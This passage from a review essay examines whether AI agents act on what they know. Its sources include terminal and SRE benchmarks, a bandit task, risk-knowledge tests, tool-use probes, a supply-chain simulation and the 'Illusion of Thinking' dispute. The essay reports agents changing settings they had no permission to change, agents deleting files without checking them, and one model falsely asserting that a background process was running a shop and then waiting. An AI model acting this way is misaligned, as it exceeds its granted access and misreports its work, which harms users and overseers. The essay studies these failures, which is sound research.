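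Bakker and Hastings blame the agent's design more than a lack of knowledge. Their scaffold ran each command in a new session, so the agent always started again in the same folder. This explains well why it failed one of the five unsolved levels. The agent had to unpack a file repeatedly in a particular folder, and its commands closely resembled the correct solution.

The explanation fits the other failures less well. Bakker and Hastings attribute two of them to GPT-4o's unfamiliarity with certain tools. The model also never recognized that another level required it to write a new script, even with extra help. The scaffold therefore seems to account for less of the shortfall than their conclusion suggests. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models complete much harder command-line work.

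Terminal-Bench is the best-known test of system administration and IT operations. It started in May 2025 with 80 tasks, including configuring networks and analysing data. Each task gives the agent a command line on an isolated virtual system. Automated tests check the result, but the benchmark does not score diagnosis separately.

Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of 89 tasks. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* shows the best score rising from 64.9% in late 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026. GPT-5.5 then reached 83.4% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which uses a corrected version of the same tasks.

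The organisers responded in July 2026 by releasing version 3.0, a new set of 74 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which had scored 83.8% on version 2.1, scored only 33.8% on the new tasks, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. For version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates to August, the organisers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and allowed eight hours for each. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Vellum, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on this version and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

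Changes to the test probably explain some of that rise, since Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 42.0% on version 4.0. Training on terminal tasks may also explain some of it. Most of the remaining technical errors in version 4.0 are refusals and exceeded output limits, which don't show that a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

### What the nearly solved benchmarks leave untested

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is nearly solved, and so are many of the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. Clark and colleagues included 34 of those repair problems in SREGym, and Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83% of them. Stronger models have appeared since. Most of these problems involve only a single fault in an application. Incident-Arena and Terminal-Bench 4.0 leave more room for improvement.

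None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can maintain a system for months. SREGym allows 30 minutes per attempt, Incident-Arena an hour and Terminal-Bench 4.0 eight hours. Every Incident-Arena run begins on a freshly built system, so an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier shortcuts, and small mistakes have little time to accumulate. Newer projects address parts of this problem. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a continuous benchmark built around changes to a system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of a system's life cycle but so far has only 12 tasks.

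These benchmarks also leave out undocumented local practice. Expert reviewers of Terminal-Bench tasks check that the instructions match what the tests require, which makes the scores fairer but removes a common difficulty of real work. A company may have an unwritten rule that nobody restarts a certain server while payroll is running, and an agent that knew everything about servers could still break that rule. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their incidents don't capture the recovery policies of particular organisations.

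Irreversible actions are hard to test realistically because a mistake in a test environment harms nobody. Still, Incident-Arena's safety checks found that in 448 of its 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

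These tests rarely check whether an agent can leave a healthy system alone. Of the repair benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only AIOpsLab has cases where the correct action is to change nothing.

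## Experiments that check whether agents act on what they know

An agent can often repair a broken server in several acceptable ways, so it can be hard to tell which one it should have chosen given what it knew. Some researchers avoid this problem by using artificial tasks in which they can calculate the right action at every step. They then check whether the model worked out the right action and whether it took that action.

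### The bandit experiment

The gambling task of Schmied and colleagues is a multi-armed bandit, in which the player chooses among coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The player has to weigh pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying less-used buttons that might give more.

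The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule handles this by giving each button a score and always pressing the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second part of the score is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. Suppose a player has made ten presses:

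| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| Green | 0 | none yet | unlimited | unlimited |

The rule chooses green because an untried button gets an unlimited bonus. Without green, it would choose blue, even though red has the higher average reward so far, because two presses are too few to estimate blue's reward well.

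Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024. At every step, the experiment went as follows:

1. The model wrote out the UCB rule.
2. It calculated a score for each button from the history of presses and rewards.
3. It chose a button, with instructions to follow the scores.
4. The researchers calculated the true scores. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if its top-scoring button was the true one, even if its arithmetic was slightly off.
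5. They classified the press as optimal if it had the highest score of all, greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried, and otherwise as "other".

In one experiment, a model played 64 games of 50 steps each, making 3,200 decisions. Its reasoning was correct in 87% of them, yet most of its button presses were greedy.

The paper gives figures of 58% for greedy presses and 21% for optimal ones, but it is unclear what these are percentages of. If they are shares of the correctly reasoned decisions, the follow-through rate is 21%. If they are shares of all decisions, it is 21/87, or about 24%. The second reading is more likely because the paper describes the 87% as the sum of a row in its results, which makes sense only if its entries are shares of all decisions. The introduction also gives the share of greedy presses after correct reasoning as 64%, which is closer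 to the 67% implied by the second reading (58/87) than to 58%. On either reading, the model took the action it had worked out less than a quarter of the time.

However, every greedy press was a failure to try something new. A press can count as greedy only while some button is still untried, because after that the best button already tried is the best button overall. In a separate test, Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button once at the start, and it then played almost as well as the UCB rule. Gemma2 27B was reluctant to explore, but that doesn't mean it generally ignored its own calculations. Training the smaller Gemma2 models on the game also made them explore more.

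The paper prints only one full response, and it is less clear-cut than the totals. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons so far. It correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores and wrote that it would explore them later, but then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. This action contradicted the model's scores but matched its conclusion, so whether it shows a knowing-doing gap depends on whether we treat the scores or the conclusion as the model's knowledge.

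### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied decisions that are closer to real computer work. In one scenario, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers collected 328 cases of risky behaviour by running agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools so that no real files are in danger. They turned each case into three tests:

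- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
- **Recognition:** the model reads the detailed record of the run and says whether it is risky.
- **Action:** the model takes over the run just before the risky action and continues it.

Another language model rated the safety of the agent's actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as avoiding the risk. Nine models took the tests. These are the results for five of them, with a last column for a version of the action test in which the agent also received detailed safety guidelines:

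| | Knew the risk | Recognised it in a record | Avoided it | Avoided it with safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |

Tang and colleagues did not calculate follow-through rates (the share of known risks that a model avoided), but these can be estimated closely from the scores. Each model knew the risk in nearly every case, so its follow-through rate must be close to the share of all risks that it avoided. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate must be about 18%.

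The weak point is the evidence that the models knew which actions were dangerous. Every case was risky, so the right answer was always "yes", and a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100%. The 98% scores therefore don't show that the models could tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The recognition test has the same flaw, but the models answered "no" in 12% to 40% of its cases, so they were not saying "yes" automatically.

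The low scores for avoiding risks also don't measure how often agents behave dangerously in ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues started with 934 runs and kept only cases in which an agent had already done something risky.

DeepSeek-R1 avoided 15.6% of the risks without safety guidelines and 69.2% with them. This improvement suggests that priorities explain much of the gap. The guidelines may have taught the model something, but it had already recognised most of the risks when asked. Without a reminder, it probably concentrated on finishing the task. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be safe mostly in conversations, and that this training carries over poorly to tool use.

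In one setup, a second copy of each model checked the agent's proposed actions and sent back objections. With this check, the models avoided 45% to 80% of the risks. A model could therefore often spot a danger in an action it had just proposed.

### Correct facts, wrong choice

The bandit experiment doesn't explain how a model can calculate the right scores and still choose the wrong button. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* examines this kind of failure in 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and in GPT-6.1, which reasons first. The 19,663 test situations come from text games, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. For each situation, the researchers asked a system factual questions and separately asked it to choose the next action.

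For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came after the system had answered every factual question correctly. A high share is expected because these systems usually got the facts right. Gemma-4-31B did so in 89% of situations, so about 89% of its errors would have followed correct answers even if knowing the facts made no difference, compared with the actual 81%. The follow-through rate, which is how often a system chose the right action after getting every fact right, is more informative. It was 79% to 90% for these six systems, compared with 62% to 70% when they got at least one fact wrong.

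Even an error after perfect answers proves little if the questions left out something important. In a household game, a system may know that it is in the kitchen holding a cup, but the right move may depend on whether the cup is clean. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* therefore sets a condition. A set of facts is sufficient if some action is right in every situation that fits those facts. In symbols, if S is the group of situations with the same answers and G(s) is the set of right actions in situation s, then:

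⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

If no action is right in all of them, a system could know all the facts and still be unable to tell which action to take.

The researchers then built 1,200 situations that meet this condition. Each had four rules, and the system had to apply the first one whose condition was true. A record of past events showed which conditions were true but also contained irrelevant facts. JEV, a commercial system from the company TypeSafe AI, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B answered questions about the conditions almost perfectly. They also chose the right action at least 99% of the time when they received only a list of the facts. When they had to do both at once, working from the record itself, they chose correctly only about 80% of the time.

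The failures had several causes, which varied by system and by task:

- **Skipping a rule.** In 125 of its 251 errors on these situations, JEV applied a later rule that was also true and ignored an earlier one.
- **Distraction.** Clef, a model from Cloudflare, often acted on facts that were true but irrelevant. Removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92%.
- **A missing sub-goal.** In household games, JEV knew the facts but often didn't know what to aim for next.
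- **The wrong object.** Gemma-4-31B often chose the right kind of action but applied it to the wrong thing, even with the facts and the sub-goal in front of it.
- **Caution.** In customer service, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the user in 16.7% of the cases where it should have used a tool, usually to make a change that the user had just confirmed.

Customer service also produced one of the largest gaps between what agents knew and what they did. The researchers edited a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the edited records correctly, but they switched actions in only 22% to 57% of the cases that required it.

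### A supply task that lasts 26 weeks

These tests cover single decisions. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) studies a longer task, in which agents order stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden problems can occur, including a congested port, a failing supplier and a closed canal. Each week the agent sees noisy signs of trouble, places an order and must write down its reasons. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

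Simply adding up an agent's costs wouldn't show whether it missed a problem or noticed it and responded badly. Deb and Krishnan therefore compare it with two computer players. The first follows a fixed rule, topping up stock to the same level every week and ignoring every sign of trouble. The second is a reference player that sees exactly the same information as the agent. It keeps track of how likely each hidden problem is, simulates about 200 possible futures and places the order that works out cheapest. The skill score shows where the agent falls between them:

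skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of agent) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of reference player)

In one game, costs were $9,101 under the fixed rule, $6,932 for the reference player and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, giving Claude a skill score of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Four models played 50 games each in July 2026. A separate language model read their weekly reasons and noted which problems they named.

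| | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill score | Games cheaper than the fixed rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The models were about equally good at detecting problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their skill scores differed widely. On average, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a rule that detects no problems.

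Deb and Krishnan call the last column the knowing-doing rate, but it is a poor measure of the gap. Shortages were more common in weeks when the model had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And an agent can avoid shortages by spending far too much, as the two weakest models seem to have done.

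In two games, agents diagnosed the problem correctly but then failed in different ways. In the game that cost it $8,539, Claude Sonnet 5 identified a congested port and cut back its orders by sea. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as cover. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. The reference player kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. In the other game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure but overreacted, ordering 80 units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

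The benchmark separates noticing a problem from responding to it, but it doesn't check whether the model knew the right response. Claude Sonnet 5 gave reasons for ordering nothing and then ordered nothing, so it acted on its own judgement, which was bad. GPT-5.4's failures to use its tools may be closer to a true gap between knowing and doing. In 87% of games with a freight price spike, it never locked in a shipping rate, even though it named the spikes in its reasons.

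The reference player knows the exact probability that each problem will start or continue, while the agents get only a description in words. This advantage may account for some of the gap between the agents' scores and 1, but it is a weak explanation for scores below 0.

*Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* describes cooperative and competitive scenarios in which models correctly inferred what others were thinking but chose actions that didn't fit those inferences.

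### Whether the knowledge could have guided the action

All of these results depend on evidence of what the model knows, but both the model's own statements and probes of its internal activity can be misleading.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. They had each model answer every question ten times without the tool, and counted the model as needing the tool if it got any of the ten answers wrong. On the arithmetic problems where they needed the calculator, three of the models used it only 25% to 30% of the time. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, used it 76% of the time, but also used it on 45% of the problems where it didn't need to.

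Cheng and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed the tool. In most cases where a model made the wrong decision about the tool, the probe was right. They conclude that the models usually recognise the need for a tool and fail to act on it.

When the researchers instead asked the models directly whether a tool was necessary, the answers on arithmetic matched the real need only slightly better than chance, with agreement between 0.07 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models then acted against their own answers in only 2% to 20% of cases. So the probe results suggest that the models know when they need a tool but don't act on it, while their answers suggest that they act on what they believe but are often wrong. Asking also changed what the models did in 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems, so it is not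 a neutral way to measure what they would have believed without the question.

The probe's success is less impressive in some cases than in others. Cheng and colleagues also let the probe decide whether to use the tool, on questions it had not seen in training. The errors that remained show how often the probe was wrong, and a program that never used the tool provides a simple comparison:

| | Model's own decisions | Decisions by the probe | Never using the tool |
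|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% wrong | 15% wrong | about 41% wrong |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% wrong | 9% wrong | about 14% wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 29% wrong | 16% wrong | about 28% wrong |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30% wrong | 20% wrong | about 26% wrong |

The probe clearly found useful information in Llama-3.1-8B, but for Qwen3-8B it did only slightly better than a program with no information would have. Even a good probe may be detecting something simpler than a model's sense of its own limits. For example, long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe that detects length can predict when the model will fail.

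Changing a piece of information inside a model can show whether the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues reversed the model's decision in 66% to 100% of cases by pushing its internal activity in the direction that their second probe associated with calling a tool. That information is clearly involved in the choice. They did not run this test on the information about need, so its role remains unknown. They report that the directions for need and for action are almost at right angles just before the model responds, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. This fits their explanation, but two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles.

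Okcu and colleagues applied the same logic to written reasoning in their grid world, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. They interrupted the model and added a sentence saying that its second choice of move was correct. If the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, it switched every time. At 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. Written text can therefore change the model's choice, but this doesn't prove that the model's own reasons do, since a sentence naming the correct move works much like an instruction.

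The same study offers some evidence of a gap without relying on a probe. The researchers recorded 161 moments at which the model's preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one. In 66 of them, the model answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly both before and after the change. Misreading the grid doesn't seem to explain those mistakes, although the six questions may not have caught every misreading.

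Okcu and colleagues also measure the gap as the value the model gives up by not making the best move, given what it seems to believe. If the best move is worth 3 on average and the model makes one worth 1, the gap is 2. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity. But the values are estimates based on the model's own moves. With four moves to choose from, those estimates predicted the right one only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, so the exact size of the gap means little.

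The most convincing design gives a model its own answers to factual questions and checks whether it then acts correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* did this with the four-rule situations, adding each system's answers to the record and asking for the action again. JEV's accuracy rose from 79% to 97%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 80% to 96%. Because the systems supplied the facts and then used them, this design doesn't assume that written reasons are honest or that a probe reads something usable. The results show that the systems had usable knowledge and had failed to apply it.

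The same remedy worked much less well on realistic tasks. Giving a system its own answers usually raised its accuracy by only two to five points, and even giving it the correct answers rarely added more than seven. Most of these errors therefore have another cause, such as a poor choice of sub-goal.

### Whether strong recent models still show the gap

The largest gaps appear in old or small models. Gemma2 27B and the models in the risk study date from 2023 to early 2025, and the tool study mainly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues found that more capable models were no better at acting on the risks they recognised, but the newest model they tested was DeepSeek-R1, so this may not hold for later models.

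GPT-6.1, the strongest model in any of these experiments, shows only a small gap on single decisions. When it got every fact right, it chose the right action 89.5% of the time, and some of its remaining choices were wrongly counted as errors. The researchers checked its choices in three text games by calculating how each game could continue. Among the moves marked wrong after it got the facts right, 34% were as good as the official answer in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third.

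On the four-rule situations, it chose correctly 93% of the time when working from the record. It had read all four conditions correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors, or about 2% of all situations. Adding its own answers made almost no difference, because most of its errors were now misreadings. Reasoning before acting seems to have removed most of the difficulty that JEV and Qwen3.8-27B had combining facts.

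In 141 of the realistic situations, all 14 of the reasonably accurate fast systems knew the facts but chose the wrong action. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of these situations.

The supply task suggests that recent models still have trouble turning a correct diagnosis into a good series of actions. GPT-5.4 noticed 88% of the hidden problems but achieved only 62% of the reference player's savings. Deb and Krishnan graded whether the models identified the problem but never asked them what the best order was, so the results can't show how much of that shortfall is a knowing-doing gap.

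## Experiments that supply the plan and measure only its execution

In the supply task, the agents may not have known the best order to place. Some experiments rule out that possibility by giving the model every fact it needs and telling it which steps to take. If the model still fails, it must have carried out the steps incorrectly.

### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on simple addition. They gave each model a table of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. The table supplied the knowledge and the named words supplied the plan. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

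Five of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. But task accuracy, the share of runs still free of mistakes, fell quickly over later turns. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, it dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to use the table. The hard part was therefore keeping track of a changing total while doing something else. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) found a similar weakness in an agent that had to total values collected over 120 steps. The agent succeeded in 4 of 10 runs when it could see every value but had no running total, and in all 10 when a 15-line program kept the total for it.

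Although every model had the same table and instructions, larger models kept an accurate running sum for longer. Being larger therefore made them more reliable at using the information they were given.

### The horizon formula

Sinha and colleagues also worked out how accuracy on single steps limits the length of a task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

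p^H = s

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 72% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 97% |

Raising the accuracy of each step, p, from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Small gains on short tests can therefore accompany large gains in the length of task a model can finish, which may help explain the rapid rise in measured time horizons.

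The formula also provides a check on the running-sum result. A 50% horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, but Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen in later turns, as the turn-by-turn scores confirm.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never recovers from a mistake, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

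Suppose an agent attempts many ten-step jobs and gets 90% of all steps right. The formula, which assumes that errors are independent, predicts that it will complete 35% of the jobs. But if it always fails the same step and gets the rest right, it will complete none. If all its errors fall in one job out of every ten, it will complete 90%. Clustering errors in fewer jobs raises the completion rate at the same step accuracy, because once an error has ruined a job, further errors in that job do no more harm. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the independence assumption as optimistic on the grounds that one error can make the next more likely.

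*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that some steps of a plan can be much harder to execute than others. It tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt gave the best strategy, and the model made each move in a separate conversation that showed only the current position. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 almost always made most moves correctly, but they failed more than half the time on a few hard ones.

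Pushkin and Abbé then had each model answer repeatedly at every move and used the answer that won the vote. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces a side, which take 288 moves, but none with 15 a side, which take only 255. Length can't explain that difference. Voting removes random slips, but it doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time. The hard moves also differed between models, so they aren't simply the difficult parts of the puzzle.

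Agents also recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. The agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Newer models may be better at this. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4%.

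If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs 54.8% of its errors without using extra steps, its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 153. But repairing only some of the errors in a run seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. Some of this difference may arise because errors in easier tasks are easier to fix.

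In other tasks, a mistake does only limited damage, so errors need not compound as the formula assumes. One bad day in a shop, for example, doesn't ruin the year. In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated shop, six of seven models scored higher over a full year than on short tasks. The comparison isn't clean, because the year-long test used a different scaffold and had no scripted crises. The exception, Gemini 3.8 Flash, asserted in four of its nine attempts that a background process was running the shop, and waited instead of acting.

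### Errors that lead to more errors

The falling accuracy in the running sum could have two causes. The growing conversation may make the task harder, or the model's own earlier mistakes may make new ones more likely, which is self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the history:

1. They replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of their own and chose what share of them would be wrong.
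2. They asked for the next update at turn 100.
3. They counted the update as correct if the model added the right number, even when the total it started from was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. But all of them became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another mistake when the history is full of them.

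Reasoning before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have steered them toward correct answers rather than likely continuations. Alternatively, earlier turns may have influenced them less because the set-up deleted their previous reasoning and their new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers. Gemma 3 models that were only told to think step by step still self-conditioned.

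Removing old turns from the conversation also reduced the effect, which supports the second explanation. Removing them works well for a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but an agent repairing a server may need something it read an hour earlier.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B lost track of the sum so early, because a run fails on task accuracy at its first mistake and self-conditioning starts only after a mistake. The effect matters more in ordinary agent work, which usually continues after an error. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found similar behaviour in roughly 48% of failures on household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general assistant questions. These are loose estimates, since an agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't come up with a better one.

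A visible correction may have the opposite effect. In Duan and colleagues' records, agents that had already recovered from one error went on to fix 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of other errors. They may have reused the earlier fix, but an error the agent could fix once was probably also easy for it.

### How far reasoning extends a single answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

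If errors were equally likely at every step, these results would imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points, too little to notice on a short test. The figures aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's result of 15 turns, which was measured with a 50% threshold and a separate answer for each word.

Nobody seems to have published scores on this test for later models, but other tests show that later models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. However, *ExeWorldBench* doesn't isolate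 execution, because a longer scene also requires more design.

### Zhang's separate pathways

Sinha and colleagues treat execution errors as slips that better models make less often. Zhang instead attributes them to the way language models work, with separate internal pathways for explaining and executing.

In Zhang's decimal test, Claude Sonnet 4 used 9.9 and 9.11 as the worked example in its explanation and compared them correctly. When asked directly, it said 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79.

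Zhang gives three reasons for such failures. First, a model's internal representation of a number mixes all the contexts in which the number appears. For example, Llama 2 7B completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but completed "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Second, the model's layers can't multiply exactly, so they store patterns from worked examples instead. Third, training to predict the next word treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication as unrelated text.

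The direct evidence for separate pathways comes from 250 arithmetic problems. Zhang wrote each one as an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result, then compared how Llama 2 7B represented the three forms. The instructions clustered separately from the other two. But instructions are a different kind of text, and any model that represents what a text is about would probably separate them. The clusters don't show that the model can't use one form when producing another.

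Zhang also claims that more scale, more training data and better prompts can't cure the problem. Later results count against this:

- **Scale:** larger models kept the running sum going for longer, even without written reasoning.
- **Training:** reinforcement learning produced models that reason before they answer, and these no longer self-conditioned. GPT-6.1, which also reasons first, showed only a small gap on single decisions.
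- **Prompts:** Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit carried a label for its place. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

Zhang would reply that written reasoning works around the limit without removing it, and the paper leaves tests of reasoning models to future work. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since models that answered immediately couldn't add up more than six words. But most leading models now reason before they answer, so the claim is little help in predicting whether a current agent will carry out what it explains.

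### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same disagreement had already become public in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles but almost never solved those beyond a certain size, and they began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size.

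Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They present this as further evidence that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. It is better evidence that finding the algorithm was not the obstacle. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning, since Shojaee and colleagues include following an algorithm.

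*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections. Long solutions come close to the models' output limits, and one model had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of people. And when Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that models have probably memorised, but the result does show that they knew the procedure.

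In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. But they showed that output limits can't explain most of the failures, because the models went wrong with plenty of room left. With 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, it came at around move 40.

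*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the need for a long answer, the model still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably solved cases with 100 pairs of people and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. These river-crossing failures seem to come from difficulty finding a solution, so execution doesn't explain every result in the dispute.

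For the Tower of Hanoi, the best evidence comes from Raju and Netrapalli. They gave models an explicit rule for choosing each move and relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. Their explanation is that small errors build up in the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of a text, until they tip it into a wrong answer. The formula they derive has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the noise, and q, the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

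accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at 100 steps:

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
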